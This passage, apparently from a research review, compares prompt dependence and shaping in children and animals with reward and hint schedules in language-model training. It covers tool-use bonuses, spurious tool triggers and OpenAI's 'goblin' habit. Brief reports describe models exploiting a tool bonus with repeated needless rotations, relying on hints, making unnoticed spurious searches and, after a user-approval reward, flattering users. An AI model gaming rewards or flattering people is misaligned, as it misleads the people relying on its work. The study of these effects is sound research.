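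Rewards can partly explain why a child learns to wait for prompts. *An Assessment of Treatment Options for Pre-existing Prompt Dependence in Children* (Gorgan, 2017) quotes the behaviour analysts McClannahan and Krantz: "Passive waiting is one of the responses that is repeatedly rewarded." Suppose a child has a 70% chance of naming a picture correctly without help, and either waiting or making a mistake brings a prompt, which she always follows correctly. If prompted and unprompted answers both earn one sweet, she gets a sweet whether she tries or waits, and waiting takes less effort. If a prompted answer earns only half a sweet, waiting earns 0.5 sweets, while trying earns an average of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

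Many teachers therefore give better rewards for unprompted responses, a practice called differential reinforcement. In *An analysis of the generalization of pretend play*, a child who smelled a flower and put it in a vase without help got praise and a favourite item, but got only praise if an adult had prompted the action. Gorgan describes a 2013 study by Cividini-Motta and Ahearn of four autistic learners with a history of prompt dependence. None learned the task when prompted and unprompted responses earned the same reward. Three did best when a prompted response earned a less attractive treat, and the fourth did best when it earned nothing.

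In three other studies that compared several reward arrangements, the best arrangement varied from learner to learner. Two of those studies also included equal rewards. In *Comparing Skill Acquisition Under Varying Onsets of Differential Reinforcement*, Campanaro, Vladescu and colleagues (2020) count ten learners across the studies of this type, and equal rewards were the most efficient for three of them.

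Campanaro and colleagues also tested when the difference in reward should begin. Starting too early risks extinguishing prompted responses before the child can respond alone, and starting too late may teach the child to wait for the prompt. Three autistic children learned to name pictures of objects or celebrities, and starting immediately was most efficient in six of seven comparisons. All three children had experienced differential reinforcement before, which may have helped.

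### Treating dependence that already exists

Most of this research is about preventing prompt dependence. Gorgan and Kodak (2019), in *Comparison of interventions to treat prompt dependence for children with developmental disabilities*, instead tried to treat it in three learners who could do certain tasks with a prompt but seldom did them alone. Gorgan's thesis gives the full results and includes a fourth learner.

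Ralph, aged 16, had to do household chores. The other three, aged 14, 5 and 4, had to say what a toy animal was doing, such as "frog jumping". They could name the animal and the action separately, but put the two together only after hearing an adult do it. Each learner had a different chore or set of phrases for each treatment:

- With longer response time, the adult waited ten seconds instead of five and never gave a prompt.
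- With fading, the adult shortened the prompt in steps, for example from "frog jumping" to "frog ju" to "fr", and rewarded prompted and unprompted answers equally.
- With differential reinforcement, a prompted answer earned praise, and an unprompted one also earned a treat, a token or a toy.

A learner had mastered a task after two sessions in a row with at least 80% unprompted correct responses.

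| Learner | Sessions with longer response time | Sessions with fading | Sessions with differential reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph, 16 | 4 | 8 | Not mastered |
| Benny, 14 | Not mastered | Not mastered | 6 |
| Mario, 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Finn, 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Gorgan and Kodak concluded that teachers should test which treatment suits each learner. When Ralph got more time to respond on the chore he had failed to master, he mastered it in two sessions. When Benny got differential reinforcement for the phrases he had failed to master with fading, he mastered them in three. Both had probably learned the task already and were waiting for help out of habit, or because waiting was still rewarded. Mario mastered his fading phrases before the adult had shortened the prompt at all, so fading can't explain his progress.

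After the prompts were removed, Benny made frequent mistakes, and those phrases then took another 45 sessions to master, including some extra practice after each error. Gorgan suggests he may have learned the mistakes.

The study provides little evidence about which treatment is best in general. Each learner switched between treatments from session to session, so the effects of one could carry over to another. Finn even mastered a set of phrases that got no treatment.

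Weyman, Imler and Kelly (2024), in *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior*, worked with a 16-year-old autistic girl they call Scarlett, who hurt herself partly because doing so got her toys. Her therapists taught her to press a button marked "Toys, please" on a tablet instead, and gradually delayed the spoken prompt to press it. She stopped asking once they had faded out the prompt.

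They then rotated four treatments in five-minute sessions. With no prompts, Scarlett averaged 0.3 unprompted requests a minute. She also averaged 0.3 when the therapists shortened the spoken prompt from "Press the button" to "P" and then to nothing. She averaged 0.5 when an unprompted request also earned her the therapist's attention, and 0.6 when a therapist guided her finger to the button if she hadn't asked within 15 seconds. Weyman and colleagues suspected that the guidance worked because Scarlett tended to avoid social contact, and she could avoid the therapist's hand by asking first.

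After this comparison the therapists gave no prompts, and she asked for toys often. Her self-injury eventually fell to zero. But because all four treatments taught the same request, Weyman and colleagues couldn't tell which had worked, or whether she had needed several.

### Tests without help

A teacher who counts only correct responses can miss prompt dependence. A child who answers every question correctly after a prompt scores 100% whether or not she could answer alone. Researchers therefore include test trials in which they present the task and wait a few seconds without helping. Learners could enter Gorgan's study only if they responded correctly after at least 80% of prompts but on no more than 20% of unprompted opportunities.

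Barall and Shillingsburg (2026), in *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism*, used unprompted trials to measure learning in 12 autistic children aged 3 to 11. They taught the children to ask for an object by pointing at it from close by. Nine learned to do this without help, and three didn't. The nine could then also point from about 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 metres away without being taught to, and they still could four weeks later. Pointing still gets children things they want after the lessons end, so the four-week result isn't evidence that behaviour lasts without reward.

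Developers sometimes fade hints in language-model training too, as the next section describes, and a model that has learned to rely on hints would have a problem like Scarlett's. Prompt dependence makes a useful behaviour disappear once the help ends. When a temporary bonus becomes a goal, almost the reverse happens, and the behaviour continues after its reward has ended and nobody wants it any more.

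The two overlap in one respect, because waiting for help is a behaviour that teachers have unintentionally rewarded. Ralph and Mario stopped waiting within about five sessions once it no longer brought a prompt. Studies in which teachers reward rough attempts and later stop rewarding them give better evidence on whether an encouraged step persists.

### Shaping by approximations

Prompts can't help much with a behaviour that the teacher can't demonstrate or guide, but she can shape it instead. Suppose a dog usually walks about 5 paces towards the house before it wanders off. Its owner first rewards any trip of 5 paces or more. Once most trips reach 8 paces, she stops rewarding shorter ones. She keeps raising the minimum until the dog walks all the way home.

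Raising the criterion helps because behaviour often becomes more varied when its reward stops. In a 1951 experiment by Joseph Antonitis, rats could poke their noses anywhere along a wide slot to get food. They came to poke in much the same place each time, but their pokes spread out again when the food stopped. In shaping, some of the dog's trips will be longer than before once the criterion rises, and the owner can reward those.

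If the trainer stays too long at one step, the dog's behavior becomes less varied. Suppose the dog's trips average 10 paces with a standard deviation of 3, and follow a bell curve. If she raises the criterion to 13, about one trip in six will qualify. After weeks of biscuits for 10 paces, the standard deviation might be only 1, and then about one trip in 740 would qualify. The dog would almost never earn a biscuit, so it could hardly learn the new criterion. The language model that showed its working 98% of the time had a similar difficulty.

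Raising the criterion too fast also fails, because if few trips qualify, the dog gets so little reward that it may stop trying. The owner then has to return to an easier step.

### Percentile schedules

Experienced trainers judge by eye when to raise the criterion. In 1973 the psychologist John Platt described a rule that could do it automatically, called a percentile schedule, and Gregory Galbicka argued in a 1994 paper for its use outside the laboratory. The rule compares each attempt with the learner's own recent attempts. The teacher chooses how many recent attempts to compare, m, and what share of attempts to reward, w. She then ranks the last m attempts from worst to best and rewards the next one if it beats the attempt in position

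k = (m + 1)(1 − w).

Suppose the owner compares each trip with the last nine and wants to reward 30% of trips. Then k = 10 × 0.7 = 7. If the last nine trips, in order of length, were 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12 paces, the seventh is 9, so a trip of 11 paces earns a biscuit. The owner then adds the 11 to the list and drops the oldest trip.

This rewards 30% of trips if the dog isn't improving and no two trips are equal. The next trip is then equally likely to take any of the ten possible places among the last nine, and it beats the seventh-ranked trip, counting from the worst, only if it falls in the top three. While the dog is improving, more than 30% of its trips will earn a reward.

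Athens, Vollmer and St. Peter Pipkin (2007) used the method in classrooms to lengthen the time that four students spent on academic work. It worked best when they compared each attempt with the last 20.

A percentile schedule is a clear example of policy-dependent feedback. When the dog's recent trips are all longer than 18 paces, an 11-pace trip earns nothing, although it earned a biscuit before. The dog can also earn biscuits at the same rate whether it typically walks 9 paces or 90. If developers pooled such rewards from every stage of training and fitted a reward model to them, they would have the same problem described earlier with early and late ratings.

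Without an upper limit, the rule can leave success unrewarded. Suppose home is 20 paces away, so no trip can be longer. Once three of the last nine trips have reached home, another complete trip only equals the seventh-ranked one and earns nothing. A dog that always goes home would therefore get no biscuits, while a dog that goes home on three trips in ten and dawdles equally on the others could get a biscuit for all three. This follows from the rule as stated here. A trainer could avoid it by always rewarding trips that reach home, which would amount to replacing encouragement with evaluation at the end of training.

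### Occasional rewards and gradual thinning

A behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time often lasts longer after the reward ends than one that was rewarded every time. In 1956 Donald Lewis and Carl Duncan had students play a slot machine that paid out at different rates. In general, the less often it had paid, the longer the students kept playing after it stopped paying.

One explanation is that the end of occasional reward is harder to notice. If every trip has earned the dog a biscuit, a single trip without one shows that something has changed. If each trip has had a one in five chance of earning a biscuit, the dog will sometimes go several trips without one even though nothing has changed. Only at 14 unrewarded trips in a row does the chance of such a run fall below 5%.

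A simple learning algorithm can do the opposite and stop sooner after occasional reward than after constant reward. Suppose a program estimates the reward for an action, lowers the estimate by 10% after each unrewarded attempt, and stops trying once the estimate is below 0.1. If every earlier attempt earned a reward of 1, the estimate is 1 when the rewards end, and the program makes 22 more attempts. If only one in five earned that reward, the estimate is about 0.2, and the program makes 7 more. We therefore can't infer from the animal and human findings whether occasional reward makes a habit more persistent in a language model.

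Occasional reward does not always make animals more persistent. In experiments by John Nevin, pigeons pecked for food under two signals, and the food came more often under one of them. When he disrupted the pecking, for example by stopping the food, the pecking rate usually fell by a smaller proportion under the signal that had brought more frequent food.

When teachers want a behaviour to last, they reward every correct response at first and then reward fewer of them, which behaviour analysts call thinning. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment*, on autistic children who tended to run away from adults, describes one child who first got a token for every completed request and later for every tenth. Another child had to walk safely for increasingly long periods, up to five minutes, to earn a reward.

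A teacher can also delay the reward. In *Evaluating Technology-Based Self-Monitoring of Performance with Differential Reinforcement for Students with Disabilities*, students who had been completing all their classroom tasks had to wait 45 to 60 minutes for their reward, and they kept up their progress for at least three sessions. Some reward continued in all these cases, so they show that a little reward can maintain a behaviour, but not that the behaviour would continue without any.

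Thinning a reward, or giving it less and less often, is a good way to maintain a finished skill. The people who trained virtual dogs reduced their praise slowly once the dog had learned its route, much as a therapist thins a reward. But thinning is a poor way to remove an intermediate behaviour that was rewarded only as a step towards the skill, because it may make that behaviour more persistent. It would be safer to stop rewarding the intermediate behaviour altogether and keep rewarding the finished skill. This is an inference from the research on occasional reward, since the teachers in these studies thinned rewards for behaviour they wanted to keep.

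### When an old behaviour comes back

A behaviour can also disappear and then return without earning any new reward. Researchers usually study this by rewarding one behaviour, then rewarding a second one instead, and finally rewarding neither. The first behaviour often reappears in this last stage. Robert Epstein reported this in pigeons in 1983 and called it resurgence.

Resurgence is a practical problem for therapists who teach children to ask for what they want instead of hitting people or hurting themselves to get it. This treatment is common, and Dawson, Zangrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands*, found 63 articles about it in just six journals over about ten years, covering 250 individual applications. It can also work quickly. In *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, a child called Jaden's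 destructive behaviour fell from 5.7 and 7.3 incidents a minute in two conditions to 1.1 and 1.3 during the treatment.

But the old behaviour may return when therapists gradually reward asking less often. Briggs and colleagues (2018) reviewed 25 applications of the treatment and found this resurgence in 19. Something similar may have happened to Scarlett. She had almost stopped hurting herself while prompts helped her to ask for toys, but the self-injury came back once she had stopped asking, averaging between 0.7 and 1.4 incidents a minute across the four treatments.

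Her new behaviour also lasted. When her therapists temporarily went back to giving her toys for self-injury, she hurt herself often but also kept asking for them at a high rate. This was a brief phase with one person, and she had only recently been getting toys by asking, so it is weak evidence of how long an unrewarded request would last.

In shaping, resurgence would mean that a learner goes back to an earlier step when the current one is no longer rewarded. A dog that has learned to walk all the way home might again stop after 10 paces if it finds no dinner there. Trainers sometimes use this return on purpose, because it gives them something to reward when they rebuild the skill.

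The softmax policy from the theory section could behave similarly. Suppose a model gives direct answers 90% of the time, answers with visible working 9% of the time because of an old bonus, and a third kind of answer 1% of the time. Direct answers then start to fail on harder problems, and training reduces only the preference for them until they make up 50% of answers. The share with visible working rises to 45% and the third kind to 5%. The old bonus has made visible working the more likely replacement, even though the working has earned no new reward. Resurgence could arise this way in a model, but pigeons and children may return to old behaviour for other reasons.

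Resurgence doesn't require a terminal goal either. A rat that returns to an old lever when a new one stops working may be trying whatever has produced food before, as an animal that only wants food should.

### When reward lowers interest

Some research suggests that reward can have the opposite effect and leave a learner less interested than before. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and a third group got nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during free play, when drawing earned no reward.

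The children who expected the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing. Those who got it as a surprise spent about 18%, and those who got nothing about 17%. Since the surprise certificate didn't reduce drawing, the certificate itself can't have caused the drop. Lepper and colleagues suggested that the children who drew to get the certificate came to see it as their reason for drawing, so they had less reason to draw once it was gone. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

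Researchers long disputed how common the effect is. Cameron and Pierce (1994) combined the results of 96 experiments and found no general loss of interest after reward. The main exception was when people expected a tangible reward and got it simply for doing a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) objected that this analysis had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had little interest to lose. In their own analysis of 128 experiments, expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on a task by about a third of a standard deviation. This time fell whether the reward was for doing the task, finishing it or doing it well.

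Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) replied with an analysis of 145 studies that separated tasks people already enjoyed from tasks they did not. They again found that tangible rewards only loosely tied to performance reduced interest in the enjoyable tasks. But rewards for reaching a set standard did not reduce interest on average, and sometimes increased it.

Both sides of the dispute found that an expected prize just for taking part can reduce interest in an enjoyable activity, and neither found that praise generally does. Deci and colleagues found that praise increased the time college students later chose to spend on a task, but had no clear effect on children. The two sides still disagree about rewards for good performance, partly because they classified the experiments differently.

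Most encouragement is praise, so these results give little reason to expect that human learners will lose interest in an activity once the encouragement stops. The results are also mainly about activities that people already liked, whereas a stepping stone is often something the learner had no interest in, like the visible working in the maths example or the first few paces towards the house. For dull tasks, Cameron and colleagues found that people who had been rewarded later chose to spend more time on the task than people who had not been. This is close to what a lasting effect of encouragement would look like, because they were free to do something else and no longer earned anything for the task. But most of these experiments measured the choice for only a few minutes, soon after the reward, and people may have returned to the task because they had become better at it.

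## Training experiments on language-model agents

Researchers can fairly easily test whether encouragement lasts in language models that call tools, such as a web search, a Python interpreter or a command that zooms in on part of an image. Models often underuse a new tool at first, so developers give a bonus for using it, and they can count the model's calls before and after the bonus ends. Most of these experiments use the group averaging described earlier for *GLM-5*.

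Programs and grading models produced the rewards, not people, so the experiments test whether a policy continues a behaviour after its reward ends. They don't test whether human raters would stop encouraging it in time, or whether a reward model would keep giving high scores to behaviour the raters used to praise. An automatic bonus also stops completely at a known step, while people tend to reduce their praise slowly and unevenly.

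### Tool calls after the bonus ended

In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using tools to zoom in, rotate or flip the image, and draw lines or points on it. Their method, ToolsRL, has two stages of 200 training steps each. In the first stage, the model earned reward for using the tools well and formatting its output correctly. For example, it earned reward for turning an upside-down page the right way up. In the second stage, it earned reward only for correct answers in the right format. It could still call tools, but doing so no longer earned reward directly.

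During stage two the model made about three to five tool calls per question. A model that skipped stage one and trained only on correct answers made about one. Dong and colleagues conclude that the stage-one rewards created a lasting habit of reasoning with tools. Stage two had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so such a penalty can't have preserved the tool use.

But the tools may still have been useful. On scanned documents that the researchers had rotated or flipped, the ToolsRL model scored 77.3%, compared with 62.6% for the model trained only on answers. Whenever rotating or flipping a page led to a correct answer, stage two rewarded that tool use too. Dong and colleagues also say that tool calls typically became more frequent as stage two went on, which would be expected of a useful skill but not of a leftover habit alone. The encouragement in stage one may have served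 its purpose by making the model good enough with the tools to benefit from them.

The tools seem to have helped much less on other tasks. On questions about tables, the ToolsRL model scored 70.2% and the model trained only on answers scored 70.6%. Yet the ToolsRL model combined several kinds of tool in about 96% of cases across the chart and table tests. Some of those calls may have been habit, but the model may also have come to rely on its tools and would then have done worse without them. Blocking the tools in the finished model would help to settle this, because any calls that could be blocked without reducing accuracy would probably be habit.

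Another comparison is better evidence of needless calls. The model whose first stage included pages that were already upright made 6.98 calls per question on the rotated documents and scored 67.1%, while the model whose first stage used only rotated and flipped pages made 4.26 calls and scored 79.4%. Their accuracy suggests that both models had completed stage two. If so, rewarding correct answers hadn't cut the first model's calls to the number the second model needed.

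### Tool use that faded

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found that a model can also stop using a tool it has learned to use. They took a model already trained to zoom in on images and trained it further on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space, such as which of two things a man in a photograph was facing. At the start, the model zoomed in on about 20% of its attempts. They then compared several ways of continuing the training.

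| Further training | Attempts that used the zoom, start to end | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Extra reward for correct answers that used the zoom | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Zoom banned throughout | None | 58.1% |
| Correct answers plus an entropy bonus | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Zoom banned, with an entropy bonus | None | 57.8% |

When only correct answers earned reward, the model had almost stopped zooming by step 80. The same thing happened with a larger set of 6,000 questions, and with a different model that answered questions about medical images and had a wider choice of tools.

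The cause of the decline is unclear. Kim and colleagues suspect that training favours shorter attempts and so discourages zooming, which adds steps. But they had already adjusted the training to reduce its bias towards short answers, and had excluded attempts that ran out of turns instead of counting them as failures.

When the bonus never ended, the model came to zoom in on every attempt, but its accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with no bonus. It zoomed about three times as often per question, mostly into the same parts of the picture. On a separate test of depth perception, it scored 74.5%, down from 77.6% before the extra training.

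Two differences could explain why tool use lasted in ToolsRL and faded here. The first is how useful the tools were. A model can hardly read an upside-down page without turning it, while banning the zoom lowered the score by only about one point. The second is how established the behaviour was. By the softmax argument from the theory section, an occasional habit fades faster than a near-constant one. It would therefore be very informative to stop the bonus for the model that always zooms and continue training it on correct answers alone.

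Zooming also seems to have helped the model learn before the model stopped using it. The model that gave up zooming still did slightly better than the one that had never been allowed to zoom. The difference was much larger with the entropy bonus, at 62.9% compared with 57.8%. Kim and colleagues compare the tools to scaffolding, which supports a building during construction and is then removed. Most teachers want a temporary aid to work this way, and here the model stopped zooming without anyone planning it.

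### Reducing a bonus on a schedule

Developers have good reason to end a tool bonus, because it can do harm while it is in force. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for using the image operations that each problem required. A version trained without penalties for wasted steps once turned a sideways image upright but then kept calling rotation tools, which spoiled the image, and the model failed the task. It had the same problem as the bicycle that rode in circles. Although the model could receive the bonus for each required rotation only once, it could still try one rotation after another in case the next one earned a bonus.

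Penalties for extra steps and inappropriate tool use raised the model's score from 55.9% to 60.1% on a test that required several tools. When Guo and colleagues kept the penalties but removed the bonuses, the score fell to 50.7%. Removing the bonuses therefore lowered the score more than allowing some wasted steps did.

Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, tried to get the benefit of a bonus without the later harm. Their method, called SPEAR, rewards a model for calling tools early in training and gradually reduces that reward to zero. They trained a model to solve maths problems with the help of a Python interpreter. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Each tool call earned another 0.1, up to a maximum of 1, and they multiplied this bonus by a weight

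μ = ½(1 + cos(πt / 200)),

where t is the training step. The weight falls slowly at first, fastest around step 100, and reaches zero at step 200. An attempt with five tool calls therefore earned an extra 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at step 100 and nothing after step 200.

They compared this schedule with no bonus and with a constant bonus. Without a bonus, the model's early programs often failed because they didn't import a module or print the result, and the model soon stopped writing code and went back to reasoning in words. With a constant bonus, it learned to use the interpreter but then made so many calls that it ran out of room to give a final answer, and its accuracy fell. The scheduled bonus avoided both problems. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, it raised the score from 56.9% to 60.1% when added to the rest of the method.

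SPEAR also provides a hint that the encouraged behaviour outlasted the bonus. In a separate experiment with a search engine, models trained this way made about 14 calls per question, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the encouragement at the start of training. They list 300 training steps, so the bonus would have been gone for the last 100. An earlier method, Search-R1, scored almost as well on average, with 49.1% compared with SPEAR's 49.3% on the larger of two models.

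This is weaker evidence than ToolsRL, because Qin and colleagues give no count for a SPEAR model trained without the bonus. SPEAR also retrains the model on its own recent successes, and gives them more weight as training goes on. If those successes included a lot of searching, retraining on them could preserve the habit even without a bonus.

### Hints that fade

Some developers give a model temporary help instead of a temporary bonus. If a model fails every attempt at a hard problem, all its attempts score the same and it learns nothing from them. A hint lets some attempts succeed. Such hints resemble the prompts teachers give students, and developers withdraw them gradually, using methods much like those of teachers.

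*LANG* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason in languages other than English, resembles most-to-least help. The model first sees a complete worked solution along with the problem, then a shorter and shorter opening part of the solution, until it sees only the problem. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) is closer to least-to-most help. The model gets no hints for the first 15% of training. After that, it gets the smallest hint that works, starting with general ideas and moving to concrete steps only if necessary.

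Other methods fade the hints separately for each problem. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) divides a hint into pieces and removes one after a fixed number of attempts. If a problem starts with three pieces and loses one every ten attempts, the model has to solve it alone after 30 attempts. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a hint only when all of the model's trial attempts at a problem earn the same reward. The amount of help depends on how good the model currently is, but the standard for a correct answer doesn't change.

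A model may also learn to use the hint rather than to solve the problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this hint reliance, and it is much like prompt dependence in children. Suppose a model is stuck on an equation that contains x² − 5x + 6. A hint to try factoring still leaves the model to find the factors, but a hint that gives them as (x − 2)(x − 3) lets it succeed without practising the step it was stuck on. The paper's method therefore measures how much each correct solution depended on its hint, and favours hints that the model can probably do without.

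Hints that suit the learner also seem to work better than hints from a stronger model. In *Teach to Learn* (2026), training with hints written by the current version of the model gave an accuracy of 50.2%, compared with 48.8% for fixed hints from a larger model.

Maths benchmarks contain no hints, so they test whether the model keeps the skill without help. After training with *Scaf-GRPO*, a model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 30.0% after ordinary training on the same data. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gain is four problems, but scores on other benchmarks rose too. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the share of training problems that came with a hint fell from about 20% when the hints began to about 15% one pass through the data later, because the model could solve more of them alone.

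Training with hints that are gradually removed can leave a lasting skill, but this is little evidence about whether an unwanted behaviour would last, because solving the problem still earns reward after the hints are gone. In the same way, a child who was taught to point still gets the toy by pointing after the lessons end.

### More tool calls without a bonus

Tool use can also grow when nobody deliberately rewards it. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) first used examples to teach a model to use a Python interpreter, then trained it on maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. During this second phase, the average number of turns in which the model called the interpreter rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per contest problem.

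Some of this increase was probably worthwhile. Before either phase, the model solved about 10% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the trained model solved 40%. To find out how many of the tool calls it needed, Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a penalty on calls. A correct answer still earned 1 and a wrong one −1, but each call now took 0.05 off the reward for a correct answer. The average number of turns fell from 6.8 to 2.8 during this training. Across three maths benchmarks, the number of turns fell by two thirds and accuracy fell by about one point. A larger model used 61% fewer turns, and its accuracy rose by about one point.

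Most of the calls had therefore contributed little. Zeng and colleagues explain the overuse by comparing free calls with penalised ones. If calls are free, a model that maximises its reward should make any call that improves its chance of answering correctly, even from 90% to 90.1%. With the penalty, the expected reward after one call is 0.95p − (1 − p), where p is the new chance of being correct. Starting from 90%, this exceeds the expected reward of 0.8 without a call only if p is above about 92.3%, so the call must add more than about 2.3 percentage points.

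This explains calls that help a little, but not calls that don't help at all. Accidental reinforcement may account for some of those if they tend to occur alongside useful calls, like the useless button that people kept pressing just before the one that worked. This is an inference, because Zeng and colleagues didn't test what reinforced individual calls.

The researchers did find that models call tools about as often when they don't need them as when they do. They gave a model called ReTool-32B easy school maths problems, which it got right at least half the time without tools, and harder ones, which it didn't. It made an average of 3.1 calls on each easy problem and 2.9 on each hard one. This looks more like a habit that any maths problem sets off than a judgement about when code would help. The calls also seem to have reduced its accuracy on the easy problems, which fell from 98% without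 tools to 92% with them. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the researchers chose the easy problems by how well the model had done without tools, and some of those successes would have been luck.

Rewarding only correct answers made tool use grow in this experiment but fade in those by Kim and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, probably because the tools weren't equally useful. Zeng and colleagues had taught their model to write code before rewarding it, so its tool calls could help from the start. In Qin and colleagues' SPEAR comparison, the model's early programs kept failing. Kim and colleagues' zoom tool worked, but it showed the model little that it couldn't already see.

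The penalty's effect is also good evidence that a model can unlearn an established habit, because Zeng and colleagues applied the penalty after the overuse had developed. Such a small penalty probably worked because the number of calls varied between attempts. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and training could favour the correct attempts that used fewer calls.

Training on comparisons between answers also reduced tool calls. Zeng and colleagues collected pairs of answers to the same problem, one with few calls and one with many, and trained ReTool-32B to prefer the one with few. The model then made 83% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about three points. This method is closer to ordinary preference training, although the researchers selected the pairs by counting calls, without human raters.

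### An irrelevant tag that triggers searches

Reward can also tie tool use to the wrong cue, as it may have done with the pigeon and the blue light. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful. They added a meaningless tag to every factual question but not to the maths problems. One tag looked like a reference to a web index. The reward depended only on the final answer.

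They then gave the model new maths problems, with and without the tag. The tag raised the model's web search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% on school maths problems, and by 19.9 percentage points on harder ones. A model trained on the same questions without tags barely changed its behaviour when the tag appeared in the test.

The searches hardly affected accuracy. The model solved 83.0% of the school problems with the tag and 84.4% without it, so someone who checked only the answers would probably not have noticed that it was searching the web for help with arithmetic.

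The same method failed with Python. When Yang and colleagues put tags that looked like code on the maths problems, the model didn't start using Python much more on tagged factual questions. They think this is because the model hadn't learned to use Python well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. Reward had probably not strengthened Python use enough to link it to the tags.

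The tags might also have differed in how strongly they suggested a tool, so Yang and colleagues swapped them. When they put the code-like tags on factual questions, the model learned to search, but the tags increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Putting the search-like tags on maths problems had no clear effect. A tag seems to cause much needless tool use only when the model has learned the tool well and the tag's meaning fits that tool. The second condition is similar to the pigeon findings, in which the birds' habits depended heavily on what they already tended to do.

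Still, the tag isn't a good example of adventitious reinforcement. The blue light was unrelated to the pigeon's food, while the tag appeared on every question that called for a search and on no others, so "search when you see the tag" was a good rule within the training data. When Yang and colleagues weakened the connection so that only 80% of the tagged questions were factual, one of the tags still increased searches on the harder maths problems by 11.7 points. At 70% it had no effect. A few coincidences would therefore probably not create such a habit, at least in a model like this one.

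The result suggests that a temporarily encouraged habit could become tied to whatever was distinctive about the period when it earned praise. For instance, if developers encouraged a model to show its working mainly on problems from one textbook, the textbook's layout alone might later prompt the model to do so. They could miss this if they tested it only on problems with a different layout.

Yang and colleagues prevented the effect by adding a penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call, with another language model judging which calls were necessary. With this penalty, the tags changed the search rate by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on maths was as good as before or better. But the penalty was part of the training from the start, so it prevented the habit rather than undoing it. Zeng and colleagues' penalty is better evidence that an existing habit can be undone. The tag experiments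 used a single small model, trained for only 30 steps and once per condition, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat.

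## Two cases in deployed chatbots

In the tag experiments, a small model learned to search the web whenever it saw a meaningless tag. Nearly the opposite happened in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, where training rewarded a habit in one setting and the habit also appeared in others. A year earlier, an update that added users' approval to the reward had made ChatGPT flatter people. OpenAI investigated both problems only after the models were in use, and had no control group for either.

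### A reward for one personality

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff looked for verbal tics in response. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was very worried.

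The increase was harder to ignore with GPT-5.4 a few months later. One of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT was "Nerdy". It worked through a system prompt (text that the developer places before the conversation) describing a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

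The system prompt could explain some whimsy, but not why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared answers the model had written to the same problems during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

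If mentioning creatures had not affected the reward, answers with creatures should have scored higher in about half the datasets and lower in the rest. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference, so the figure shows only the direction of the preference. The reward may also have favoured playful answers in general, which often mentioned goblins. In either case, training would have made goblins more frequent.

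### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but OpenAI found that the use of creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. For example, if the rate rose from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it, both rates would have quadrupled, though the second increase would be a hundred times smaller in absolute terms.

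The softmax policy from the theory section would behave this way if it used a single numerical preference for goblins in every setting. Raising that preference by a fixed amount would multiply the odds of a goblin by the same factor in all of them. A large language model is much more complicated, so this is only a possible explanation.

It also shows why a control group matters. Anything else in training that raised the shared preference would have produced the same parallel growth. To rule this out, OpenAI would have needed a second copy of the model, trained in the same way but without the Nerdy reward. The audit makes the reward the most likely cause, but the investigation can't establish how many of the goblin mentions outside Nerdy it caused.

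Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments on the same question. They trained small open models on example answers that always included the word "goblin", using a single system prompt, and then tested them with other system prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor instead, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under others.

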